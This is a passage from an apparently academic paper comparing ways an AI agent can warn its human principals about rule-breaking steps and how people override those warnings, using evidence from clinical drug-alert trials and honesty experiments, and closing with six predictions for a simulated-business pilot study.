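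| Required reason that nobody reads | Little change | Little change, with a ready excuse | Moderate to high |
| Reason that others can read | Some improvement | Deterrence or better cover stories | Low |
| Comparison with colleagues | Small improvement | Possibly more concealment | Low |
| Expert review after the override | Useful if harm is slow | Useful if the reviewer can punish | Moderate |
| Short pause or extra click | Catches slips | No change | Moderate |
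| Consent from a second person | Large improvement | Depends on that person's independence | Moderate |
| Refusal with no override | Stops what the agent detects | Stops it until they find another route | High on stopping, low on net benefit |

Better targeting has the best clinical support, from the Dutch intensive care trial. If the agent checks the case file for a warrant before it warns, a principal who knows there isn't one could add a false document, but that takes more effort and risk than clicking "override".

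The clinical evidence for tiering warnings by severity is weaker, and tiering depends on the agent grading offences accurately. The labels would mean little if the agent called most of its warnings "serious".

Strom's first trial found no benefit from requiring a response to the warfarin alert. A similar requirement is unlikely to help mistaken principals, who have no more reason than doctors to think carefully about a menu. The honesty-advice experiments suggest that it is also unlikely to help knowing principals, unless somebody reads their answers.

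Showing colleagues the reason for an override is the design whose effect is hardest to predict. It worked in the antibiotic trial, but a police supervisor's colleagues might approve of a search despite the legal warning. Visible reasons could then lead to more overrides, as officers learn from each other which explanations nobody questions. Comparing people's override rates has the same weakness.

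Later review could still lead a principal to correct a false tax return, but after a phone search it can only help to punish the supervisor or exclude the evidence.

Requiring a second person's consent is more promising because two people must agree instead of one. The nearly hard stop in Philadelphia had a large effect, though it also caused delays. In Köbis's experiments, some human agents refused dishonest orders, which suggests that a second person might resist even a determined principal. But those agents were strangers to the principal, and a subordinate would have much less freedom to refuse.

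The model supports the outright refusal that O'Keefe and colleagues want in high-stakes settings. But the clinical record can't show how often an AI agent's mistakes about the law would block urgent, lawful actions.

### Predictions that a pilot could refute

Researchers can't ethically arrange real crimes, but they could pay people to direct an agent through a long series of simulated business tasks in which breaking a rule earns more money. In some tasks, the agent would propose a step that breaks a rule and warn about it. The researchers would explain the rules to a random half of the participants beforehand, to create knowing principals, while the others would learn about a violation only from the warning. The clinical evidence and the honesty experiments suggest the following results:

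1. When about one warning in ten is right, participants who didn't know the rule will override more than half of the correct warnings. If they override fewer, drug alerts are a poor guide to legal warnings.
2. Raising the share of correct warnings to about half will reduce overrides of correct warnings by at least 10 percentage points among participants who didn't know the rule, and by less among those who did. An equal or larger fall in the second group would refute the claim that accuracy mainly helps mistaken principals.
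3. Requiring a reason from a menu that nobody reads will change the override rate by less than 5 points in either group.
4. If an auditor checks every reason against the facts before participants are paid, those who knew the rule will override at least 10 points less often. No fall would mean that even a log with real consequences does little to deter people.
5. Among participants who give the agent a vague instruction to maximise profit, at least a third will back down when it describes the violation and asks for an explicit order. If nearly all of them continue, vague instructions were a convenience and not a way to avoid responsibility.
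6. Assistants who operate the agent for someone else will override more correct warnings than the decision-makers themselves when the violation looks like a mistake, and fewer when it looks deliberate. If they override equally often in both cases, they are probably not reading the warnings.
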